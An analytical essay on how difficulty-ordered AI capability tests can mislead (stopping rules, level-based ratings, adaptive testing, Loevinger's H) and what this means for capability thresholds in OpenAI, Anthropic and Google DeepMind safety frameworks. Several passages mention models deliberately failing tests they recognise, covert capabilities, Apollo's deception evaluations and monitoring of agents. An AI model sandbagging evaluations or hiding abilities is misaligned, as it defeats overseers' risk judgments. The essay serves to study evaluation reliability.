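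If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests after the first level at which a model solved nothing, it would not have run the professional challenges on the final o1-preview, which solved 7.3% of them but none of the collegiate ones. Stopping only after two failed levels in a row would have avoided this. But with only three levels, that rule saves work only on models that solve nothing at either of the two easiest levels.

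The retest suggests that the zero came mostly from the test itself. Under a stopping rule, a fault at one level would therefore have left the tester with no results for the level above. The tester would also have missed the strange result that might have led someone to look for the fault.

Stopping a test early can lower a total score but never raise it. Chen and colleagues estimated the loss for a vocabulary test of 144 words in blocks of 12, using results from 209 six-year-olds. Examiners normally stop after a block with eight or more errors. Stopping after four or more would end the test even for a child who knew eight of the 12 words in a block. It would have shortened the median test from 108 words to 72, but half the children would have lost about 15 points or more, and one would have lost 39.

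Some tests also start children at a point suited to their age and give them credit for the easier items before it. *Performance of a Receptive Language Test among Young Children in Madagascar* describes a vocabulary test in which researchers expected translation to make some words easier and others harder, which could bias scores under such rules. Similarly, an AI system's score on a test ordered for people will be too high if the system gets credit for easy levels it would have failed.

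### Scoring by the highest level passed

OpenAI's o1 system card includes tests by Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems could deceive their developers. Apollo rated a model's capability as strong if it passed at least half the tasks in a section at the hard level, moderate if it did so only at the medium level, weak if only at the easy level, and very weak if it did not do so at any level. Apollo rated o1-preview moderate and GPT-4o weak on tasks that a model could solve only by modifying itself.

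These invented results show what such a rating leaves out, if the bar is 50% at every level:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | 50% | Strong |
| B | 50% | 0% | 50% | Strong |
| C | 100% | 90% | 40% | Moderate |

Models A and B get the same rating, although B failed every medium task. B also ranks above C, which passed more tasks in total. The rating is defensible if "strong" only means that a model can do many of the hard tasks. But anyone who sees only the rating would assume B can also do the medium tasks, and would have no reason to check whether it passed the hard ones by a shortcut.

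With few tasks, luck can decide the rating. One of Apollo's sections had four tasks and another had five. A model with a 30% chance of passing each task at the hard level would be rated strong 35% of the time in the four-task section, where it needs two passes, but 16% of the time in the five-task section, where it needs three.

On OpenAI's hacking challenges, this rule would have rated the final o1-preview very weak, because it solved only 43% of the high-school challenges. In the retest it solved 50% of them and would have been rated weak. Both ratings leave out the professional challenges the model solved, much as a stopping rule would, but the tester would still have those results and could publish them.

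### An easy subset in place of the whole

Chan and colleagues recommend running each MLE-bench competition at least three times, with 24 hours on one GPU per run. Three runs take 5,400 GPU-hours for all 75 competitions and 1,584 for the 22 Low ones, which they offer as a "lite" version. The Low competitions account for 158 gigabytes of the benchmark's 3.3 terabytes of data.

The Low scores rank AI systems in nearly the same order as the scores on all competitions. Across the 26 entries on the maintainers' leaderboard, the rank correlation between the two is 0.97. This is partly because the overall score includes the Low competitions, but the correlation between the Low score and the score on the other 53 competitions is still 0.94.

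As with METR's curve, much of the fit comes from a wide range of ability, since the Low scores run from 5% to 91%. Among the eight entries that scored between 60% and 70% on Low, the rank correlation with the overall score is only about 0.2. Three of those eight have the same Low score:

| Scaffold and model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeroo, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.2% | 44.7% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
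| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 34.2% | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% |

Someone who ran only the lite version would have called these three systems equal, although Leeroo won more than twice as many medals as R&D-Agent on the Medium competitions. R&D-Agent ran for 12 hours and the other two for 24. This difference in running time may matter more on long projects, an effect that an easy subset would also hide.

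Known faults are also more common in the lite version. The maintainers list problems with five of the 22 Low competitions and six of the other 53. Three of the five, including the tabular competition described earlier, have tightly bunched human scores, so a tiny difference in quality can decide whether a system wins a medal.

Chan and colleagues say Low allows a fair comparison on one column of the leaderboard, but they don't present it as a substitute for the full ranking, and they ask for scores on every level. The lite version is enough to tell a weak system from a strong one, but not to choose between systems with similar Low scores.

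### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing uses earlier answers to avoid questions that are far too easy or too hard for the test-taker, because their results are predictable. In the two-parameter item response formula, the information a question gives about ability is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of a correct answer and a is the question's discrimination. Information is highest when P is 50%. With a = 2, a question at exactly the test-taker's level has an information value of 1, and one that is two units too easy has a value of 0.07. It would take about 14 of the easy questions to learn as much as from the well-matched one.

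*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that starts with a question of medium difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It picks each next question at random from the five most informative ones and stops once the estimate is precise enough. On a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 questions, about 41 questions gave an estimate close to the one from the full set.

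These savings depend on having the right difficulties. Suppose a test has three ledger tasks and three plant disease tasks, like those in the first section, with difficulties based on people's results. The ledgers are at −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5, and the diseases are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A model with wide knowledge but poor tracking passes every disease task and fails every ledger. After a pass it gets the next harder task, and after a failure the next easier one. Two tasks are equally close to the middle, so the test could start with either:

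| First task | Difficulties of the tasks given | Results | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 | Fail, fail, fail | Below −2.5 |
| Plant disease | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | Pass, pass, pass | Above 2.5 |

The same model ends up at the bottom or the top of the scale depending on the first task. More tasks of the same kinds wouldn't fix this, because the test would keep choosing easier ledgers or harder diseases. The usual margin of error wouldn't reveal the problem either. Li and colleagues calculate it from the questions asked and the estimated ability, so it doesn't depend on whether the answers fit the difficulty scale.

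Giving the model all six tasks would reveal the problem only to someone who looked at the result for each task. If every task has the same discrimination, the ability estimate depends only on how many the model passes. This model would get an estimate of 0, the same as a model that passed the three ledger tasks and failed the three disease tasks.

### Checking the order with Loevinger's H

A tester can check whether a set of tasks forms a ladder by counting violations of the order, meaning cases where a model passes a harder task and fails an easier one. Some violations are bound to happen, so the psychologist Jane Loevinger's coefficient H compares them with the number expected if the tasks were unrelated. *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* gives it in this form:

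H = 1 − (observed violations) / (expected violations)

H is 1 if nobody violates the order, and about 0 if the results look unrelated. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* (Stochl, Jones and Croudace, 2012) gives the usual rules of thumb. The items don't form a usable scale if H is below 0.3. The scale is weak from 0.3 to 0.4, medium from 0.4 to 0.5, and strong above 0.5.

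Here are invented results for eight models on three tasks:

| Number of models | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Two of the eight models fail the easy task and two pass the medium one. If those results were unrelated, the expected number of models doing both would be 8 × 2/8 × 2/8, or 0.5. The other pairs work the same way:

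| Pair of tasks | Observed violations | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 0 | 0.5 |
| Easy and hard | 0 | 1.25 |
| Medium and hard | 3 | 3.75 |
| Total | 3 | 5.5 |

H is therefore 1 − 3/5.5, or 0.45, which counts as a medium scale. But three models passed exactly one of the medium and hard tasks, and all three passed the hard one, so those two labels are in the wrong order for this group. H for that pair alone is 1 − 3/3.75, or 0.2, so testers should report H for each pair of neighbouring levels as well as for the whole suite.

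H also depends on how the items are ordered. Researchers usually order them by how many test-takers pass each one. Here, that would put the hard task before the medium one, and H would be exactly 1, because the models' results fit that order perfectly even though it differs from the labels. To test the labels, the tester has to fix the order in advance.

A high H doesn't prove that the order of difficulty is the same for every model. Koopman and Braeken (2024), in *Investigating the Ordering Structure of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory*, recommend comparing levels separately among test-takers with similar scores on the rest of the test. Their weaker standard requires the average result to be better on the easier level for test-takers of every ability, while their stronger one requires every task in the easier level to be easier than every task in the harder level.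 Stopping a test after a failed level requires only the weaker standard, but stopping after a few failed tasks requires something closer to the stronger one. The invented hacking challenges in the earlier section fail even the weaker standard, because which set was easier depended on the model's ability.

### What the remedies cost

The safest remedy is to run every level, whatever the results on earlier ones. Examiners stop early partly because people get tired and discouraged by questions far beyond their ability. With AI systems, the main drawback of running every level is the computing time, though the full MLE-bench takes more than three times as much as the lite version.

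Testing a sample from each level requires fewer runs than testing the full set. A sample of 22 MLE-bench competitions in the same proportions as the full set would have 7 Low, 11 Medium and 4 High. It would need as many runs as the lite version but would process more data, because the Low competitions average about 7 gigabytes each and the others about 59. Each High competition would count for 25 percentage points of the High score, so the sample could detect only large differences at that level.

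Small samples also miss rare successes. A model with a 7.3% pass rate would have had about a 53% chance of solving at least one of ten professional hacking challenges, and about a 90% chance of solving at least one of 30. Testing ten after the model failed at the collegiate level would have been better than stopping, but only slightly more likely than not to reveal the reversal.

Another remedy is to base difficulties on models' answers instead of people's. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination (how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones). They then gave adaptive tests to six other models at many points during training. To check the scores, they compared each model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests similar skills.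 With 100 questions, the ranks differed by an average of 8.7 places for the adaptive tests and 16.9 for accuracy on randomly chosen questions.

Most of that improvement came from the scoring. When Hofmann and colleagues chose questions at random but still estimated ability with the item response formula, the difference was 10.6 places. Adaptive selection did more to steady the scores between points in training. It also largely avoided questions with wrong answer keys, which tend to be poor at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. On a broad exam benchmark, a mislabeled question came up about once per 100 adaptive tests, compared with about 75 times per 100 random tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests.

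Estimating difficulty from model results requires many models to answer every question first. Li and colleagues used more than 3,000. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicted full scores well from 5% of the questions with results from only 30 models, but its method performed poorly with far fewer. MLE-bench's leaderboard has only 26 entries, and several of them share a scaffold. Difficulty estimated from models also doesn't show how hard a task is for a person, which many readers want to know.

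Publishing results for each task takes little extra work, because the tester already has them. It lets other people calculate H, recalibrate the difficulties and notice when a model fails easy tasks but passes hard ones. Every entry on MLE-bench's leaderboard has grading reports for its runs, which are more useful for this purpose than three percentages. If the tasks are sensitive, a developer could number them and publish only each one's difficulty level and result.

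### Will the order hold for the next models?

Difficulties based on today's models may be wrong for later ones. One reason, Hofmann and colleagues point out, is that the formula gives the same difficulty to every question that all 102 models failed. A stronger model would quickly reach those questions, and the test couldn't be used to tell which were harder. The researchers recommend updating the difficulties regularly.

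Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how much this matters. On 19 benchmarks, they predicted models' full scores from 50 questions each. In one test, the models used for calibration were similar to the new ones. In the other, calibration used the weaker half of the models and the new ones came from the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of their 11 methods:

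| Method | New models similar | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Formula fitted to the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory, combined with grouping similar questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample, corrected using other models' results | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that worked best for similar models was among the worst for stronger ones. The item response method lost its advantage but did about as well as a random sample, so the old difficulties no longer helped but weren't badly misleading either. The last method kept some of its advantage because it starts from a random sample and uses the older models only to adjust the result.

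Li and colleagues found a smaller decline when they divided models by date. They estimated the difficulty of school science questions using 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested those estimates on 322 later models. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, on a scale where models ranged from about −3 to 3. This was an easier test than Zhang and colleagues' because later models aren't necessarily stronger.

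Both studies used benchmarks of separate questions, and results on long projects may differ. MLE-bench suggests that the order of whole levels can change. If the maintainers had swapped the Medium and High labels to match the early reversals, the new order would have been wrong for every leaderboard entry since mid-November 2025. Those reversals may have been due to chance, which is another reason not to relabel levels based on a few related systems. Sampling tasks at random from every level avoids the problem, since the average score doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of difficulty.

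## Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

Wrongly assuming that a system would fail a benchmark's harder tasks usually leads to an inaccurate score. AI developers make similar assumptions when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection, and a mistake there could matter far more.

Many developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

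### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases it, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development. Test scores don't automatically determine these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. The framework's second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach when it published a companion document on new laws in May.

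Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its early-warning tests inform a broader assessment of what a model can do, which ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a second set of levels, called tracked capability levels, in some areas.

Anthropic has moved furthest from a simple rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy matched each capability level with required safeguards and committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, relies on regular risk reports, in which the company argues how large each risk is, and on outside reviews of those reports. Anthropic still sets thresholds, and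 revised two of them in the period before its August report, but it now addresses whether a model has crossed one as part of a long written argument.

### Human terms in thresholds and tests

All three companies have defined thresholds by comparison with people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has also used comparisons with people to label the difficulty of its hacking tasks.

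| Source | Area | Human term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Known biological and chemical weapons | Meaningful help for "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| OpenAI, High | AI research | Like giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Hacking | Working attacks on many well-defended systems "without human intervention" |
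| Anthropic, before the 2026 rewrite | AI research | Automating the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | AI research | Automating the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking tests | Technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert |

Anthropic's earlier policy also measured capability by how long tasks take people. One of its early checkpoints was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

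"Novice" describes the person who gets the help, so a developer can test the threshold directly by giving novices the model and measuring how much better they do. Which tasks would be hard for the model by itself doesn't matter for that test. "Entry-level researcher" instead compares the model with a worker, and an AI system may never match any worker closely. Epoch's tests of office work suggest that a system might do most of a senior engineer's work and still fail at something an intern does every day.

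The UK institute's levels are difficulty labels like the ones on OpenAI's hacking challenges, so higher-level tasks could also turn out to be easier for models than lower-level ones. So far the overall trend has followed the expected order. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks. Earlier models had already completed a fair share of the apprentice-level ones.

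### What a success and a failure each show

A model that passes a hard task without using a shortcut has the ability the task requires, even if it failed tasks rated as easier. Shortcuts make a pass weaker evidence of that ability. Suppose that models with a dangerous ability pass a hard test 60% of the time and models without it pass 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by 60. If a shortcut lets models without the ability pass 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 3.

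Developers can often tell whether a model passed a task in the intended way, because an expert can read its solution. That is how OpenAI knew that most of its early models' solutions to professional hacking challenges used routes the organizers hadn't planned.

Failure requires more care. A rule-out inference concludes from failure on some tests that a system lacks a more advanced ability. If the system failed the advanced task itself, the conclusion needs only enough attempts and a fair test. If it failed an easier task, the conclusion also needs the order of difficulty to hold for AI systems. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

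odds after failure = odds before × P(fail | capable) / P(fail | incapable)

Failing an easier test is stronger evidence that a system lacks the advanced ability when systems with that ability rarely fail the test. Suppose systems without the ability fail it 95% of the time. If systems with the ability fail it 2% of the time, a failure divides the odds that a system has the ability by about 48 (0.95/0.02). If they fail it 30% of the time, a failure divides the odds by only about 3.

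Suppose the developer thought before the test that there was a 20% chance the model was capable. This is how the conclusion depends on the failure rate of capable systems:

| Capable systems that fail the easier test | A failure divides the odds by | Chance the model is capable after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 | 0.5% |
| 12% | 8 | 3% |
| 30% | 3 | 7% |
| 95% | 1 | 20% |

The second row shows the effect of a small chance that a test is broken. If one test in ten has a fault that makes every system fail, and capable systems fail 2% of working tests, their overall failure rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 12%. A 10% chance that a capable model deliberately fails has the same effect. Either possibility makes a failure about six times weaker as evidence that a system lacks the capability, even if the tests are correctly ordered by difficulty.

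### More tests and the missing number

Giving the model several easier tests can provide much stronger evidence than giving it one, but only if capable systems don't tend to fail the same tests together. Suppose incapable systems fail each of three tests 95% of the time, independently, and capable systems fail each 30% of the time. If the capable systems' failures are also independent, failing all three tests divides the odds that a system is capable by about 32. If the same 30% of capable systems lack a skill that all three tests require, failing all three divides the odds by less than 3, which is no better than one test.

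Tests that need different skills would help more, as would choosing an easier task that is a necessary part of the harder one. If an attack requires a working program, a model that can't write one can't carry out the attack alone, whichever task people find harder. Even then, someone else might supply the missing part. For example, a chemist could use a model for planning and do the lab work themselves.

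The failure rate of capable systems is the hardest number to get. If many models already have an ability, a developer can count how many of them fail the easier test. But a threshold is most useful before any model has reached it, when there are no capable systems to count. Human results are a natural substitute then, but the reversals show that they can be misleading.

Results from the first capable models don't give a precise failure rate either. If ten of them all passed the easier test, the true failure rate among capable models could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% bound used for the hacking challenges. At that rate, failing the test divides the odds that a model is capable by less than 4. If the ten models share much of their training, their results are even less informative about a model built differently.

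### The rating of o1-preview

In its September 2024 system card for o1-preview, OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk low despite the reversal, and it didn't use the high-school results in its risk ratings. Excluding them meant that a weak result on high-school challenges couldn't be mistaken for evidence that the model would fail at professional hacking.

The low rating didn't depend on the order of the other two levels either, because OpenAI had run the professional challenges and the final model failed more than 90% of them.

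The rating did depend on another assumption about relative difficulty, between contests and the real world. OpenAI had to assume that a model that fails most contest challenges would also be of little help in finding and exploiting flaws in real systems. This is plausible, because there is no guarantee that a real target has a flaw. But a contest challenge may also be harder than a real attack in some ways, because contest challenges are designed as puzzles, while many real systems run old software with flaws that anyone can look up.

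The December retest raised o1-preview's scores at every level, so the first test had probably understated its ability. OpenAI still rated the full o1 model's cybersecurity risk as low. The original rating therefore seems to have left enough margin for the measurement error, although OpenAI made both ratings using the same standards.

METR was more cautious about the same model. In the September card, it wrote that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the abilities of o1-preview and o1-mini. Their results had improved substantially as METR adjusted the software around them, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. In terms of the formula, METR thought a capable model could easily have failed its tests. METR was looking at general autonomy and OpenAI was rating hacking, so their conclusions don't conflict, but only METR explained why failures on its tests were weak evidence.

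### When the tests are too easy

Before Claude Mythos 5's release in June 2026, METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some that METR had never seen a public model solve. METR concluded that these tasks couldn't provide a bound and that it would need to develop harder ones.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". One reason may have been that the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Even if people find such choices easy, any long research project involves choosing what to measure, so a model that often chooses badly will be unreliable at the whole project.

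That argument is better evidence that a model is unreliable than that it is unable. A model that chooses badly in one project out of three could still finish the other two, and someone who runs many projects at once might not mind the failures. METR acknowledged that a more confident judgment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

METR's September review of Mythos 5.1 relied mostly on Anthropic's results on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and trends from earlier models. METR added only a few tests of its own. Trends in AI results avoid some of the problems with relying on how hard tasks are for humans, because they compare models with earlier models. But they work badly if ability jumps suddenly, which is when a warning would be most useful.

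### A survey in place of a test

Anthropic had the same problem with its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that models had already mastered most of the tests of autonomy, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

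People who use a model every day see it do the work in question, so surveying them avoids having to infer its ability from easier tasks. But 16 responses is a small sample. Even if all 16 people had said that the model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 17% of the staff they represent might have disagreed. A larger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether the majority was right.

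METR (2026), in its summary of the review, also criticized how Anthropic had framed the questions and pointed out that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". A broader objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. Anthropic had in effect tied the danger to full automation, but some of the danger might arise earlier, so a model's failure to automate research fully doesn't rule it out.

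METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in an important field. The lack of such reports is evidence against the capability that doesn't depend on ranking tasks by difficulty. Many people were using the model by then, and someone would probably have shown it automating a whole field of research if it could. This argument is much weaker for an unreleased model, or for an ability that users would want to hide.

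### The August report and its reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly relies on its models lacking an ability. The first main claim in its section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt: the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognize tests more often than the company thinks.

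A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model might have recognized the test and failed on purpose. And if abilities change suddenly, a failure in July may be poor evidence of what a model can do in September.

METR published reviews of two parts of this report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk.

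The argument therefore depends mostly on the rule-out inference. If a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, it matters less whether its goals are bad or its monitors miss things. If the judgment about its abilities is wrong, the argument must rely on safeguards that the reviewers trusted less. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little opportunity to test that judgment themselves.

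METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private information. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk but was less confident in it than in February, because models had mastered its best task-based tests.

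### When a developer can't rule an ability out

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing in August 2026, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

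OpenAI based the decision on strong early results and expert assessments, without waiting for proof that Astra met either definition. The company tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Anthropic had made a similar choice in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

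This approach makes reversals less dangerous. If the default is to add safeguards, a puzzling failure on an easy task isn't a reason to remove them unless someone shows that the failure is informative. However, some models will get safeguards they don't need. Irregular later found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which suggests that OpenAI may have been too cautious about part of the definition. That finding is more direct evidence than a failure on an easier contest, because it concerns the kind of target the threshold describes.

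A developer can also decide too late that it can't rule out a capability. OpenAI announced its decision after seeing strong results, so the approach still depends on tests that capable models are likely to pass. If a model did badly on those tests because of an unrelated weakness, the developer might never consider whether the capability could be ruled out.

### In defence of human-based thresholds

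Those who defend defining thresholds in human terms can fairly reply that a threshold has to describe harm in the world. Governments care whether a novice can make a weapon, and a difficulty scale based only on AI results would not show that. Replacing "novice" with a score on such a scale would make the threshold easier to measure but much harder to justify.

This is a good reason to define thresholds in human terms, but not to choose tests by human difficulty. A developer can define a threshold by reference to a novice and still ask whether a dangerous model would get the test questions right. Human difficulty is a reasonable first guess at AI difficulty where human results predict AI results well, as they do in METR's fitted curve across a wide range of software tasks, but it is a poor guide to whether a single failure on an easy task is meaningful.

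Test results are also only one input. OpenAI's advisory group and Google DeepMind's broader assessments can take account of a strange pattern of results, and a good expert who saw that o1-preview scored zero on the collegiate challenges would check whether the challenges worked. But experts also judge what should be hard largely by what people find hard. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability, so outsiders may not be able to tell how its experts handled a case like this.

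Safety margins do the most to address the problem, because they allow a test to be somewhat wrong about a model's ability without leading to disaster. Google DeepMind applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, and Anthropic's early warning threshold is meant to come before serious danger. Because of this margin, METR could think that threshold had plausibly been crossed and still consider the risk low.

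A safety margin based on human skill levels can fail if models learn skills in a different order than people do. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model passes half of the practitioner-level hacking tasks, because the danger starts with expert-level ones. This gives plenty of warning if models learn practitioner skills first. But a model that learns to find one rare and valuable kind of flaw, while still failing most practitioner tasks, would become dangerous without triggering the safeguards. Lowering the threshold to apprentice tasks wouldn't reliably help, since the model might fail those as well. A more reliable fix would be to run some expert-level tasks on every model, regardless of its scores on lower-level tasks.
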